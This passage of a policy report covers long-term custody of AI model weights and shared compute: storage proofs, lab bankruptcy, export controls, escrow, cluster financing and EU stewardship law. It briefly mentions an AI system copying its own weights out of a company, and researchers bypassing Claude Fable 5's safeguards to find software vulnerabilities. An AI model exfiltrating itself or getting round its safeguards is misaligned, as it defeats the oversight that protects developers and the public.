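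1. When the laboratory archives a model, software divides the file into blocks and computes a short tag for each block. The laboratory registers a fingerprint of the file, a small piece of data against which people can test later answers.
2. At regular intervals a checker picks several hundred blocks at random. The laboratory cannot know in advance which ones.
3. The laboratory reads those blocks and combines them with their tags into a single short answer.
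4. Anyone can test the answer against the registered fingerprint. If one of the chosen blocks is missing, the laboratory cannot produce a correct answer unless it guesses what the block contained.

The check is cheap because it reads only a sample. If a share *p* of the blocks is missing, a block picked at random is intact with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that a check of *c* blocks finds at least one missing is therefore

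**P = 1 − (1 − p)^c**

If 1 percent of the blocks are missing and the checker asks for 460, the chance that all 460 are intact is 0.99 to the power 460, or just under 1 percent. So the check detects the loss about 99 percent of the time. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues give the same result for a file of 10,000 blocks in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, and it hardly changes for larger files. The 2-terabyte model would have 2 million blocks of 1 megabyte, and a check would still read only 460 of them.

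Smaller losses are harder to catch, as the formula shows for the same 460 blocks:

| Share of the file missing | Chance that one check detects it | Chance that twelve monthly checks detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 99 percent | Almost certain |
| 0.1 percent | 37 percent | 99.6 percent |
| 0.01 percent | 4.5 percent | 42 percent |
| One block in 2 million | 0.02 percent | 0.3 percent |

So the checks would soon expose a laboratory that deleted a model to reuse the space, but they might miss a small accidental loss for years. Ateniese and colleagues solve this by adding spare blocks from which the holder can rebuild lost ones. In a simple version, every four blocks get two spares, and the data can be recovered if any two of the six are lost. An attacker would have to destroy three blocks from the same group to damage the file, so the scheme encrypts and shuffles the spares to hide the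 groups. An attacker who deletes blocks blindly has to delete so many that a spot check will probably detect the loss.

The proposal estimates that storing a multi-terabyte model would cost a few hundred dollars a year, or about $10,000 over thirty years with backup copies. That is close to the $14,400 for a single 2-terabyte copy at the rate above, and either sum is tiny compared with the cost of training the model.

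The proof shows only that the laboratory still has the file it registered. That file might not be the model that customers used, and a laboratory could pass the check with 2 terabytes of zeros if that was what it had registered. An outside auditor would have to compare the file with the running model at the time of registration. The auditor should probably also make the tags, because a laboratory that held the secret key behind them could invent valid answers for blocks it had lost. Ateniese and colleagues assume that the file's owner and the company storing it are separate parties, but a laboratory archiving its own model is both.

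Even with a perfect proof, the promise would last only as long as the company. A company with a 2 percent chance of closing each year has about a 55 percent chance of lasting thirty years. Mowshowitz suggests that a laboratory could arrange for another party, such as a trust or a public archive, to take over the weights if it closes and hold them until they are safe to release.

### Whether to keep a dangerous model

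Häggström thinks Anthropic should not have made an unconditional promise to preserve weights. He imagines a company discovering after release that its model is extremely good at designing biological weapons. Keeping the weights might then be reckless, because a thief could steal them or an AI system could copy them out of the company. He also rejects the safety reason for preservation, because developers who adopt a policy for fear of provoking an AI system should not have deployed that system.

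Researchers might want to study such a model to learn how it acquired the ability and how to recognise it in others. A reader of Häggström's essay proposed keeping the weights in a secure, offline facility for a limited period and then deleting them. That seems a reasonable compromise for most cases and fits the view in *Model weight preservation* that companies should qualify their promises. The deletion would be hard to verify, though, because a laboratory can prove that it still has a file, but no similar test can prove that it has destroyed every copy.

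### An invented laboratory goes bankrupt

Suppose an AI laboratory is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in San Francisco. It trained a large general model itself and also sells a medical model, which it made by fine-tuning weights licensed from another developer. It rents its chips from a cloud company. One hospital chain has a licence to run the large model on its own machines, and all other customers use the models online.

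The laboratory runs out of money and files for bankruptcy under Chapter 11, which normally leaves its managers in charge while they reorganise or sell the business. Under Chapter 7, a trustee would take over and sell its assets. Section 541 of the Bankruptcy Code puts all the laboratory's property and rights into an estate for the benefit of its creditors. Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues stress in *AI Assets in Bankruptcy* that bankruptcy does not enlarge those rights.

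| Asset | What the estate holds | Whether a buyer could get it |
|---|---|---|
| The large model's weights | Ownership, probably as a trade secret | Yes, and they are worth most if they are still secret |
| The medical model's weights | The fine-tuned file, subject to the licence on the original | Probably only if the original developer agrees |
| The cloud contract | A right to rent chips, with a duty to pay for them | Usually, if somebody pays the arrears and the buyer can show that it will pay in future |
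| Licensed training data | Permission to use it | Often not, because many licences forbid transfer |
| Customers' conversations | The records, subject to the laboratory's privacy policy | Only if the sale fits that policy or a court approves it after a special review |

The large model is likely to be the failed company's most valuable asset. Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* explains that the law protects weights mainly as trade secrets, if at all, and only if their owner has made reasonable efforts to keep them secret. A laboratory in trouble may already have dismissed its security staff. If the weights leaked, the creditors would lose much of the sale price, so whoever runs the estate has a good reason to guard the file until it is sold.

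Section 365 covers contracts under which both sides still have substantial duties. The laboratory may keep such a contract, transfer it to a buyer or reject it, and a clause forbidding transfer is usually unenforceable. Intellectual property licences are a major exception. Courts have held that a bankrupt company cannot transfer a non-exclusive patent or copyright licence without the licensor's consent, and this may also apply to the licence behind the medical model.

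Courts also disagree about whether the company may keep such a licence itself. According to Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026), courts in the Third, Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits apply a "hypothetical" test, under which a company that could not transfer the licence cannot keep it either, even if it never intended a transfer. The First and Fifth Circuits apply an "actual" test, which prevents a company from keeping the licence only if it does intend to transfer it. California is in the Ninth Circuit and Delaware in the Third, so the invented laboratory would probably face the stricter test in either obvious place to file. The original developer could then end the medical model by refusing consent, or charge a high price for giving it.

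The hospital chain is in a stronger position. Under section 365(n), a customer with a licence to intellectual property may keep using it after a bankrupt supplier rejects the contract, as long as the customer keeps paying royalties. Baker Donelson thinks a licence to secret weights probably qualifies. A customer who only sent questions over the internet has no copy to keep and may be left with only a claim for money.

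Under section 363 the laboratory can then sell its assets quickly and free of earlier liens and claims. If the cloud company had a lien on the weights, it would normally get a claim on the sale price instead. People the model had already injured would usually have to claim against the estate, which might not have enough to pay them. If the laboratory had made a promise like Anthropic's, the buyer would probably be free to ignore it. Retired models would be most at risk, because few buyers would want them and the Code lets a trustee abandon property that is worth little to the creditors.

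Almost none of this has come before a court, so a judge who has to decide who may buy a powerful model will have hardly any precedent to follow. The best-known AI bankruptcy is that of Builder.ai, which offered to build apps with AI and entered Chapter 7 in Delaware in June 2025. Creditors and the press focused on claims of "AI washing", meaning that the company had exaggerated what its AI could do. Chafetz and colleagues cite a newspaper investigation into whether human programmers had done much of the work. They conclude that bankruptcy lawyers need technical experts to establish whether a company has the model it claims to have. But the law firms Morgan Lewis and Baker Donelson both think the case settled very little about weights, since the dispute was mostly about fraud and business failure.

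### Who checks that the buyer can keep the weights secure

Bankruptcy law makes nobody generally responsible for checking whether a buyer can protect the weights. The judge mainly considers whether the sale is a sound decision for the estate and its creditors, who will usually prefer the highest bid.

Customers' personal data gets more protection. If a sale would conflict with the bankrupt company's privacy policy, the court can approve it only after an independent ombudsman has examined it. Baker Donelson describes this process in the 2025 case of 23andMe, a genetic-testing company that tried to sell its customers' data. State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission intervened, and the court approved a sale to a non-profit affiliated with the company's founder. The invented laboratory's chat records might go through a similar review, but its weights would not, even though they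 could do more damage if misused.

A foreign buyer may face a stricter security check. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), chaired by the Treasury Secretary, reviews foreign purchases for risks to national security. Skadden (2019) expected the committee's wider powers to bring more bankruptcy sales under review. According to Kirkland & Ellis (2026), the committee can now demand a filing for an unreported deal, restrict how the buyer runs the business, monitor it for years and inspect its sites.

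Advance filing is compulsory only for some deals. The law firm Buchanan lists those involving technology that needs US export authorisation, and certain purchases by companies in which a foreign government has a substantial interest. Whether a sale of weights must be filed therefore depends largely on whether the export rules cover them. *Preventing Foreign Adversaries from Exfiltrating National Security Technologies Through Bankruptcy Proceedings* (2020) argues that foreign investors have used bankruptcy to get around such rules. It cites the 2017 auction of the mining company Molycorp, which it says gave the Chinese company Shenghe Resources the mining rights to the only rare-earth mine in the United States.

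Even when the committee does review a sale, the review comes late because, as the American College of Bankruptcy points out, a buyer cannot ask for clearance until there is a deal to examine. Meanwhile the estate may be losing money every week. Backlogs can make the wait longer. Covington's *Update on Current CFIUS Operations and Key Takeaways from 2025 Annual Report* (2026) attributes a substantial one to a government shutdown from February to April 2026. To avoid the delay, creditors might accept less money from a buyer who needs no clearance.

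The government can also undo a completed sale. Fenwick's *Trump Blocks $2.9M Chip Deal Over National Security Concerns* describes a January 2026 White House order to unwind EMCORE's April 2024 sale of chip technology. EMCORE was not bankrupt, but the order shows that even a small deal can attract attention. Such an order would come too late for weights, because the buyer could already have copied them.

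None of these checks would stop an American company with poor security from buying the weights, if it kept them in the country and let no foreign nationals handle them. The company would have some reason to protect a secret it had paid for, but a theft could harm outsiders much more than it harmed the company.

### Escrow and encrypted custody

A customer can prepare for its supplier's failure through escrow. The developer leaves a copy of the weights with a neutral agent, who gives it to the customer if the developer becomes insolvent. Software customers have long used similar arrangements for source code, and Baker Donelson reports growing interest in escrow as AI suppliers fail. Section 365(n) can help enforce the arrangement because it also covers agreements that supplement a licence.

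Escrow could suit a hospital that depends heavily on one model. The deposit would have to include the software that runs the model, and the hospital would still need chips to run it on. But escrow creates another copy that could be stolen. If a hundred customers had the same right to the weights, the developer's insolvency could send a closed model to a hundred organisations, some of them with weak security. Unless the contract requires it, the escrow agent has no reason to check anything except whether the developer is insolvent.

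Encryption might reduce that risk. In September 2026 the security company OPAQUE published the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that lets a developer hand over encrypted weights and control where a customer can unlock them. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* explains how it works. When the customer's program starts, it requests a single-use challenge from a service called a key broker. The processor, and if required the AI chip, returns signed evidence of the hardware and software that are running. The broker compares this evidence with the conditions the developer signed, and releases the decryption key only if they match. The developer can withdraw access later.

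OPAQUE says it has run this exchange on an Nvidia chip and on AMD and Intel servers, but it has published only a developer preview, and outsiders can confirm much less. The public demonstration runs on an ordinary computer with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 published tests check the protocol's logic but skip the cryptographic verification of the AI chip. A more basic weakness is that an attacker who extracts a signing key from the hardware can produce signatures that look valid. Researchers have documented physical attacks on such chips.

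Even if the technology worked, someone would have to keep the key broker running. If the developer failed and nobody paid for the broker, the hospital's copy could become useless the next time its servers restarted. If the estate sold the right to sign conditions along with the weights, the hospital would depend on the buyer's terms. The contract could name an independent body to take over the broker, but that body would need funding from someone other than the failed developer.

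### When a government interrupts access

A developer can lose the ability to offer a model even when the company is solvent and the model's files are intact. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, wherever they were. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the order, which applied even to the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

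According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government imposed the controls because researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that the technique exposed none of the abilities that made Mythos dangerous. It still trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) confirms. Customers regained access the next day.

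The legal basis for the order is uncertain. According to a blog essay in the Harvard Law Review, the Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence. It is not settled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a question from abroad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the letter relied on rules about military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, which nobody had used before to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

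Anthropic kept its preservation promise throughout the suspension because the promise covers the weights file, not the service. Its other models stayed online. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to identify every system that calls a restricted model and to check any substitute before switching to it. An outside custodian of closed weights could receive a similar order. If its staff were international, some of its engineers might have to stop working on the model they maintained.

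## Who keeps shared compute running after the first funding ends?

Chips age, unlike stored weights, so anyone who wants shared compute to last has to buy most of it again every few years. The original funding may not cover the replacements.

### What a cluster costs after the purchase

Suppose a university buys 1,000 AI chips at $30,000 each and expects them to stay useful for five years. To afford new ones at the end, it has to set aside a fifth of the price every year. It also has to power the chips. If *N* chips cost *c* dollars each, last *L* years and draw *k* kilowatts each, and electricity costs *p* dollars per kilowatt-hour, the two costs together are

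**yearly cost = N × (c / L + 8,760 × k × p)**

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. At 1 kilowatt per chip and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the university needs $6 million a year for replacements and about $0.7 million for electricity. Staff, floor space and cooling cost extra.

The useful life of the chips matters most and is the hardest input to estimate. Compute Law Blog's *Distressed AI data centers and bankruptcy*, an unsigned article that relies on second-hand figures, reports that many operators spread the cost of their chips over six years in their accounts. Engineers estimate a life of three to four years, and some analysts only two to three. The university would have to save $5 million a year if the chips last six years and $10 million if they last three. Doubling the price of electricity would add only $0.7 million.

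If a grant pays only for the chips, the university must pay for electricity and engineers from the first year, so its bills do not jump in the sixth. If 5 percent of the working chips fail each year and nobody replaces them, 774 of the original 1,000 still work after five years and 599 after ten. But the university has no savings, and a full set of new chips costs $30 million.

Running the old chips can make sense for a while. Each one uses about $700 of electricity a year, while a new one costs $6,700 a year, including the money set aside to replace it. On these figures alone, a new chip is cheaper per unit of work only if it does nearly ten times as much. If staff and floor space cost another $1,500 a year per chip, old or new, that falls to just under four times. So a cluster without a replacement fund can decline slowly instead of stopping, although research groups that need the newest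 models will probably leave early.

The university cluster in the first section shut down over a smaller expense. Its grant also covered electricity and engineers, so all its funding ended on the same day. A funder could delay such a shutdown by holding back part of the grant for later running costs. Three more years of electricity for 1,000 chips would cost about $2.1 million, or 7 percent of the purchase price.

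### Five public schemes

In the United States, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers computing time that agencies and companies contribute. California has passed a law to plan a public cluster, CalCompute, and its colleges already pool chips in a separate network, CENIC AIR. In Europe, the EU and member states buy supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which also supports a network of "AI factories" and plans to buy time at larger "gigafactories" that others will build.

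| Scheme | Who owns the machines | Who operates them | Who pays for replacements | When the commitment ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | The agencies, companies and universities that contribute them | The same contributors, while an operations centre runs the shared portal | Each contributor, if it chooses to | The centre's award lasts up to five years from September 2026 |
| CalCompute | A public body, if possible the University of California | Its own staff | Undecided | It has not begun |
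| CENIC AIR | Each campus | A central team | Presumably each campus | No common end date |
| EuroHPC AI factories | EuroHPC | A hosting institution | EuroHPC may pay for upgrades | Five years after the machine passes its acceptance test, at the earliest |
| EU gigafactories | A consortium or project company | The same consortium or company | The consortium, largely from selling computing time | Draft rules require the consortium to last at least five years |

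### What the $35 million for NAIRR buys

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a pilot of NAIRR in January 2024 with 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners. The pilot connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources in its first two and a half years (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations*). On 1 September 2026, the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that NSF had awarded it $35 million over five years to run an operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center.

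The new centre will build a national portal, help users, coordinate the contributors and gradually take over suitable jobs from the pilot. It will not own the research machines. NSF's call for bids, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), bars the centre from spending the award on buying or operating the hardware that researchers use, or on running competitions for new resources. The centre therefore cannot use the award to relieve a shortage of chips.

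The award comes to $7 million a year, slightly more than the cost of powering and replacing 1,000 chips under the formula. The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the Californian scheme, equates the pilot's capacity with about 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips and considers that too little for national needs. Powering and replacing 5,000 chips would cost about $33.5 million a year at the prices assumed above, nearly five times the centre's budget.

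Separating the portal from the machines lets the centre specialise in helping users and keeps researchers from losing everything if one company withdraws. Public money also pays for some of the hardware through other programmes. The Texas centre, for example, leads a separate NSF computing facility that will serve NAIRR users, and NSF expects a programme of state and regional hubs to expand access further.

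But private partners contribute their resources in kind, and a company that contributes to attract future customers can stop once it has enough of them. The portal could then keep working but offer fewer computing hours. Users could complain through the user forum that NSF requires, which has its own elected chair and board, but the forum does not control the money for new machines.

NSF will review the San Diego team's performance after 24 months and may renew the award for five more years, which gives the team a reason to do its job well. But renewal also depends on NAIRR's priorities and available funds, so a centre that met every target could still close if the government had less to spend.

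### California's unfunded cluster and its working one

CalCompute would recombine most of the bundle described in the first section. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, calls for a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform" with its own staff to operate and maintain it. A 14-member consortium must first write a framework for the cluster and deliver it in a report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. In the report, the consortium must estimate the cost of both building and maintaining the cluster and recommend where the money could come from.

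None of this takes effect until the legislature appropriates money for it. The UC Academic Senate's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that the legislature had not done so by late April, and according to a copy of the UC CalCompute Coalition's website from May, nobody had yet appointed the consortium for the same reason. Without an appropriation, there is no consortium to meet the January deadline. On 1 September lawmakers passed an amendment to the state budget. The California Legislature's *Budget Act of 2026* (2026) earmarks $17 million for grants through the agency responsible for CalCompute. None of these grants are for the cluster, but the budget could include money for it elsewhere.

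Even a funded consortium would have no lasting stake in the cluster, because its members serve without pay and it dissolves as soon as it submits its report. That would be long before anyone learned whether its plan for replacing the chips worked. The University of California could accept private donations for the cluster, but it would probably still have to ask the legislature for more money every few years.

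A partnership with industry might be quicker. At the April meeting, Mandy Terrill, a technology official at UC San Francisco, suggested that Californian companies could build a system and supply processors while the university provided data and training for models. If the companies kept ownership of the machines, that plan would be hard to reconcile with a fully owned platform. The university was also considering a scheme of its own and a regional consortium with federal funding.

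CENIC, the organisation that runs a fibre network linking California's schools, libraries and universities, also has a shared AI computing scheme called CENIC AIR, which needed no new statute. Colleges buy chips and install them on their own sites, while CENIC and the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC) handle operations, security and support. Bruch (2026) reports in *How SDSC and CENIC Are Bringing AI Infrastructure to California's Classrooms* that the scheme had 1,044 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip) at more than 20 campuses by March 2026.

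The central team exists because few colleges could run such machines alone. Frank Würthwein, director of the San Diego centre, says only 14 of California's more than 400 accredited institutions are the kind of research universities that might afford their own administrators, security specialists and support staff.

A campus that owns chips has some reason to replace them, because its own students and researchers lose out if it does not. The cost is also manageable, since an average campus has about 50 of the GPUs and replacing them would take roughly $300,000 a year at the price assumed above, or less with cheaper GPUs. Campuses that buy in different years will not all face the bill at once.

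Sharing weakens this incentive. If a college can use its neighbours' spare chips, it may put off buying its own and hope the others don't do the same. Bruch mentions no rule that requires a college to replace its chips or reduces its access if it doesn't. A simple rule could give each college hours on the network in proportion to the working chips it supplied in the past year.

The campuses also depend on the San Diego centre, which leads the NAIRR operations centre, to keep their machines usable. If the San Diego centre lost its funding or its engineers, many of the more than 20 campuses would own chips they could not run by themselves.

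CalMatters' *Why California's Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the state's community colleges have asked for $21 million next year to develop a more independent AI network. The full amount would buy 700 chips at $30,000 each. But one year's appropriation would leave the colleges with the same problem in year six as the university with a purchase-only grant.

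The California State University system has contracts with OpenAI worth about $56 million that run through 2029. Such a contract leaves OpenAI to replace the hardware, and a spokesperson for the University of California told CalMatters that OpenAI's models are more advanced than open-weight ones. But the universities own nothing when they stop paying. Chris Lupo of Cal Poly San Luis Obispo warned that an outside company might change its model during a researcher's experiment.

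### How EuroHPC plans for the end of a machine's life

The EU has written down more about the end of a machine's life than the American schemes have. Once a supercomputer has run at its host institution for at least five years, a standard contract term in Law Insider's *End of the operations of the EuroHPC supercomputer Clause Samples* lets EuroHPC give it to the host, sell it to someone else or take it out of service. Both sides must agree, and EuroHPC's governing board must approve.

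A clause like this prevents the confusion of the invented university cluster because it specifies who decides, but it does not provide a successor. EuroHPC's original 2018 proposal, excerpted in Politieke Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2018)8* (2018), defined a supercomputer's total cost as purchase plus operation and maintenance until transfer, sale or decommissioning. The EU has since replaced the regulation that followed, but the definition shows how a budget can cover one machine's full cost and include nothing for the next. A host that accepts an old machine as a gift must also pay for its electricity.

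According to a 2025 European Commission proposal published by the Austrian Parliament, a 2024 amendment allowed EuroHPC to acquire, upgrade and operate AI factories, the most advanced of which will have up to 25,000 AI processors. At $30,000 each, keeping that many chips current would cost $150 million a year, compared with about $17.5 million for their electricity. An EU budget could cover this, but it would have to do so again for every generation of chips.

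The gigafactories shift part of the burden to investors. According to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*, the Commission is offering up to €10 billion in EU and national funding for as many as seven sites, and expects at least €20 billion in private money. EuroHPC and 18 member states will jointly buy computing time there, and the consortium or project company will have to keep the machines attractive to customers.

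The Commission will pay in two phases. A smaller project can receive up to €100 million from the EU in the first phase and €400 million in the second, and a larger one can receive twice as much. Since up to 80 percent of the EU money comes in the second phase, investors have a reason to stay beyond the first. They may not have a reason to stay for the second generation of chips, because the minimum life of a consortium in draft wording in EU Monitor is five years, about as long as the first chips are likely to remain useful. The public buyers could give them one by promising to buy computing time in later years only from sites that have renewed their hardware.

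The Commission planned to stop taking applications on 12 November 2026 and choose the winners by early 2027. Each site has up to 18 months from signing its contract to start operating. If a consortium signs in mid-2027, its site could open as late as the end of 2028, two and a half years after the call.

### Who holds the machines when a private tenant stops paying

Private companies can build faster because they borrow against the machines and the rent they expect. Often a large technology company and its investors set up a special-purpose company, a separate firm that exists mainly to own one project. This firm borrows money to pay for the data centre, leases it to the technology company and repays the loan from the rent. If the project fails, the lenders can usually claim only what the special-purpose company owns and whatever its backers guaranteed.

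Meta's data centre in Louisiana is one of the largest examples. Compute Law Blog reports that the asset manager Blue Owl Capital owns 80 percent of the special-purpose company, Beignet Investor, and Meta owns 20 percent. The company borrowed $27 billion from investors including Pimco, BlackRock and Apollo. Meta has a 20-year lease, but from 2033 it can leave by paying a guarantee of up to $28 billion.

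The blog warns that lenders could lose heavily if Meta left, but if the guarantee is as large as the blog says, it could cover all of the original loans. The lenders would then have little reason to care what happened to the building afterward. Blue Owl and its partners would own a data centre designed for very power-hungry equipment and would need to find another tenant or another use for it.

In other deals the chips themselves secure the loan. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, arranged a $7.5 billion loan of this kind in 2024, according to the blog. Suppose the operator of a 1,000-chip cluster borrows $21 million against its $30 million of chips and repays an equal part each year for five years. If the chips lose 40 percent of their value every year, the lender's position changes as follows:

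| End of year | Still owed | Resale value of the chips | If the operator defaults and the lender sells the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $16.8 million | $18.0 million | The sale covers the debt |
| 2 | $12.6 million | $10.8 million | The lender loses $1.8 million |
| 3 | $8.4 million | $6.5 million | The lender loses $1.9 million |
| 4 | $4.2 million | $3.9 million | The lender loses $0.3 million |
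| 5 | Nothing | $2.3 million | The lender has no claim left |

A default can start with the operator's customers. For example, a start-up renting most of the cluster might close in the second year, leaving the operator unable to pay the instalments. The lender may then ask for more collateral because the chips are worth less than the debt. If the operator cannot provide any, the lender can foreclose, taking the chips and selling them.

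A lender has no use for 1,000 chips, so it will look for a buyer. Compute Law Blog says that the likely buyers of distressed data centres are a few very large companies, such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta, which can wait for a low price. The machines would probably be back in use before long, but the new owner would choose its own customers. A research group that had rented time on the old cluster might have only a claim for its prepaid hours.

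In years two to four, the lender in the table loses money if it forecloses. It may do better to give the operator more time, which would keep the service running for customers. Lenders also care about cooling, repairs and theft, since these affect the resale price. Their interest ends with the last instalment, even if the chips still work and people still depend on them, so *t* in the first section's formula can never be longer than the loan. During the loan, it makes little difference to the lender whether customers use the chips for cancer research or for fraud, as long as they pay and the authorities do not intervene.

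A lender that also owns shares in the borrower has reason to think beyond the loan. According to SVDaily's *General Compute Scores $400 Million Debt Facility* (2026), a company announcement, the investment firm Upper90 both lends to and owns shares in General Compute, a start-up that rents out specialised chips for running models. The shares will keep their value only if the company has a future after the loan, so Upper90 has some reason to want a second generation of machines, although it can also sell the shares.

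General Compute's machines might be easier to move than Meta's after a default. The company says they need only air cooling and 20 kilowatts per rack, so they fit into existing data centres. But fewer buyers know how to use them than know how to use Nvidia's chips.

This is largely untested. Compute Law Blog found no major company devoted to AI data centres that had filed for Chapter 11 by May 2026, and no court has decided whether a special-purpose company's data centre would stay out of its parent's bankruptcy. The blog compares the present boom with the telecoms bubble of the late 1990s, when companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre that mostly went unused at first. Unused fibre could stay in the ground until a new owner needed it, and thousands of Californian institutions still use the network that CENIC runs, which dates from those years. Idle chips, however, would be worth little by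 the time demand returned.

### What a lasting stake costs in speed and scale

A private operator has the clearest reason to buy a second generation of chips, because it keeps the profit from them, but it will buy them only while rents are high enough. If customers use the 1,000 chips 60 percent of the time and pay $2 per chip per hour, the rate assumed in the previous section, the operator earns about $10.5 million a year. That covers electricity and replacements and leaves $3.8 million for everything else. At $1 an hour, the operator earns only $5.3 million. That is seven times the electricity bill, so it keeps the old chips running, but it can't afford to replace them.

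According to Compute Law Blog, H100 rents have fallen roughly 70 to 90 percent from their 2023 peak. Newer chips do more work and can rent for more, so low H100 rents do not prove that buying new chips is unprofitable. But they do mean that a cluster's users cannot count on its owner having a profit motive to keep it running every year.

In CENIC AIR, the institution that owns the chips also uses them, so a campus may replace its chips even when renting them out would lose money. The drawback is that the network is small, with about 4 percent as many chips as the largest planned AI factory. Würthwein told CalMatters that only Texas has a larger shared network of this kind, and that both are tiny compared with the computing power of commercial companies.

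The NAIRR pilot gave up ownership for speed by borrowing existing machines. It could reach more than 400 research teams and educators in its first 18 months because nobody first had to agree on who would replace the hardware. CalCompute, by contrast, would settle ownership before buying anything. California's governor signed the CalCompute law in September 2025, and by May 2026 the project had neither money nor a consortium.

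A donor could avoid repeated appeals for money by spending less on the first set of chips and investing the rest. Cal Poly San Luis Obispo built its AI data centre after a $3 million gift from the estate of Robert Noyce, a co-founder of Intel. A gift of that size would buy 100 chips at $30,000 each. If the gift also had to pay for replacements every five years forever, and investments earned 4 percent a year after inflation, the university could spend only $500,000 on chips and would have to invest the other $2.5 million. The investment would return $100,000 a year, enough to replace 16 chips every five years, but the little left over would not cover the cost of powering them all.

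A campus that wants to train a generation of students now might reasonably prefer 100 chips for five years to 16 chips forever, especially if it expects computing to become much cheaper. The choice is harder for a hospital or a public service that will still need the machines after the five years are up.

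## Can a foundation or another named body act as long-term custodian?

A hospital that expects to need the same model for decades will want a lasting body to commit to looking after it. A foundation, a national library or a public agency could do this, since none of them has investors who may want to sell. EU law already defines one such role, but it covers only part of the work.

### The EU's open-source software steward

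The Cyber Resilience Act is an EU regulation on the security of software and connected devices. Many commercial products contain free software that no company sells, and the Act created the "open-source software steward" to make some organisation responsible for it. The definition in Article 3(14), which appears in the official text on EUR-Lex, has several parts:

- A steward is "a legal person, other than a manufacturer". Rybczynska (2025), in *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act*, lists foundations, non-profits and companies as candidates. An individual volunteer cannot be one, as OSADL's *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?* points out. Draft guidance that the European Commission published in March 2026 treats each product separately, so a company can be the manufacturer of a version it sells and the steward of a version it gives away.
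- It must aim to give systematic support "on a sustained basis" to the development of specific products. Hosting the code, running the developers' platform, and governing or steering the project all count as support.
- The products must be free and open-source software.
- They must be "intended for commercial activities", which includes free components that other companies build into what they sell.
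- The steward "ensures the viability" of the products, meaning that it plays a main part in keeping them going.

A steward's duties are light. Article 24, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024), requires a steward to write a cybersecurity policy that encourages developers to build secure software, fix vulnerabilities and share what they learn about them. If the national authority that enforces product rules asks for help reducing a risk, the steward must cooperate and hand over its policy. A steward that takes part in development must also report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and any steward must report severe incidents that affect the systems it provides to developers. An early warning is due within 24 hours and fuller details within 72 hours.

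OpenSSF, a Linux Foundation body that works on the security of open-source software, summarises a steward's duties under Article 24 as publishing a policy, providing a contact point, answering officials' questions and filing the required reports. The article does not oblige a steward to repair anything itself.

The Act's reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026, and most of the rest applies from 11 December 2027. The recital that gives these dates does not mention stewards separately, and their duty to report comes from Article 24, so there is some doubt about which date applies to them. A cautious foundation would start reporting from the earlier date.

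Article 64(10) of the Act exempts stewards from administrative fines, as the European Commission confirms on its page about open-source software. A manufacturer that breaks the rules may have to pay up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide turnover. As first published, the exemption did not cover paragraph 2 of the article, which sets the highest fines and applies to failures to report. *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) extended it to that paragraph. According to a recital, member states should not impose other financial penalties on stewards either. Authorities can still order a steward to correct a breach.

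Sparing stewards from fines makes sense if small foundations would otherwise stop helping. But according to OpenSSF, an organisation may cease to be a project's steward once it stops giving sustained support, and should then announce the change. The Act regulates organisations that already look after software but does not oblige them to continue. There would still be nobody with a duty to maintain the closed firm's model in the first section's table.

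### Whether published weights count as open-source software

Article 3(4) defines software as the part of an information system "which consists of computer code". According to the European Commission's draft guidance, computer code generally means machine code (the binary instructions a processor executes) or source code (the instructions programmers write). Weights are numbers that a separate program reads and multiplies. On this reading, llama.cpp is software but the model it loads is only data.

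A lawyer could argue the opposite. The guidance treats a printer and its drivers as a single product, even if the customer downloads the drivers separately, because the printer cannot work without them. A program for running a language model likewise cannot work without weights. Some file formats can also store executable code alongside the weights, so a file may contain software even if the weights themselves do not legally count as software. CMS's *AI in every product the 24 hour reporting duty included* reports that security researchers found about 100 models on a large repository that ran malicious code as soon as someone loaded them.

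Weights that count as software would still have to be free and open-source. Article 3(48) requires a licence that lets everyone use, modify and redistribute the software, and source code that is "openly shared". The Llama 3.1 licence fails because it restricts use. Many other models have permissive licences that would probably pass.

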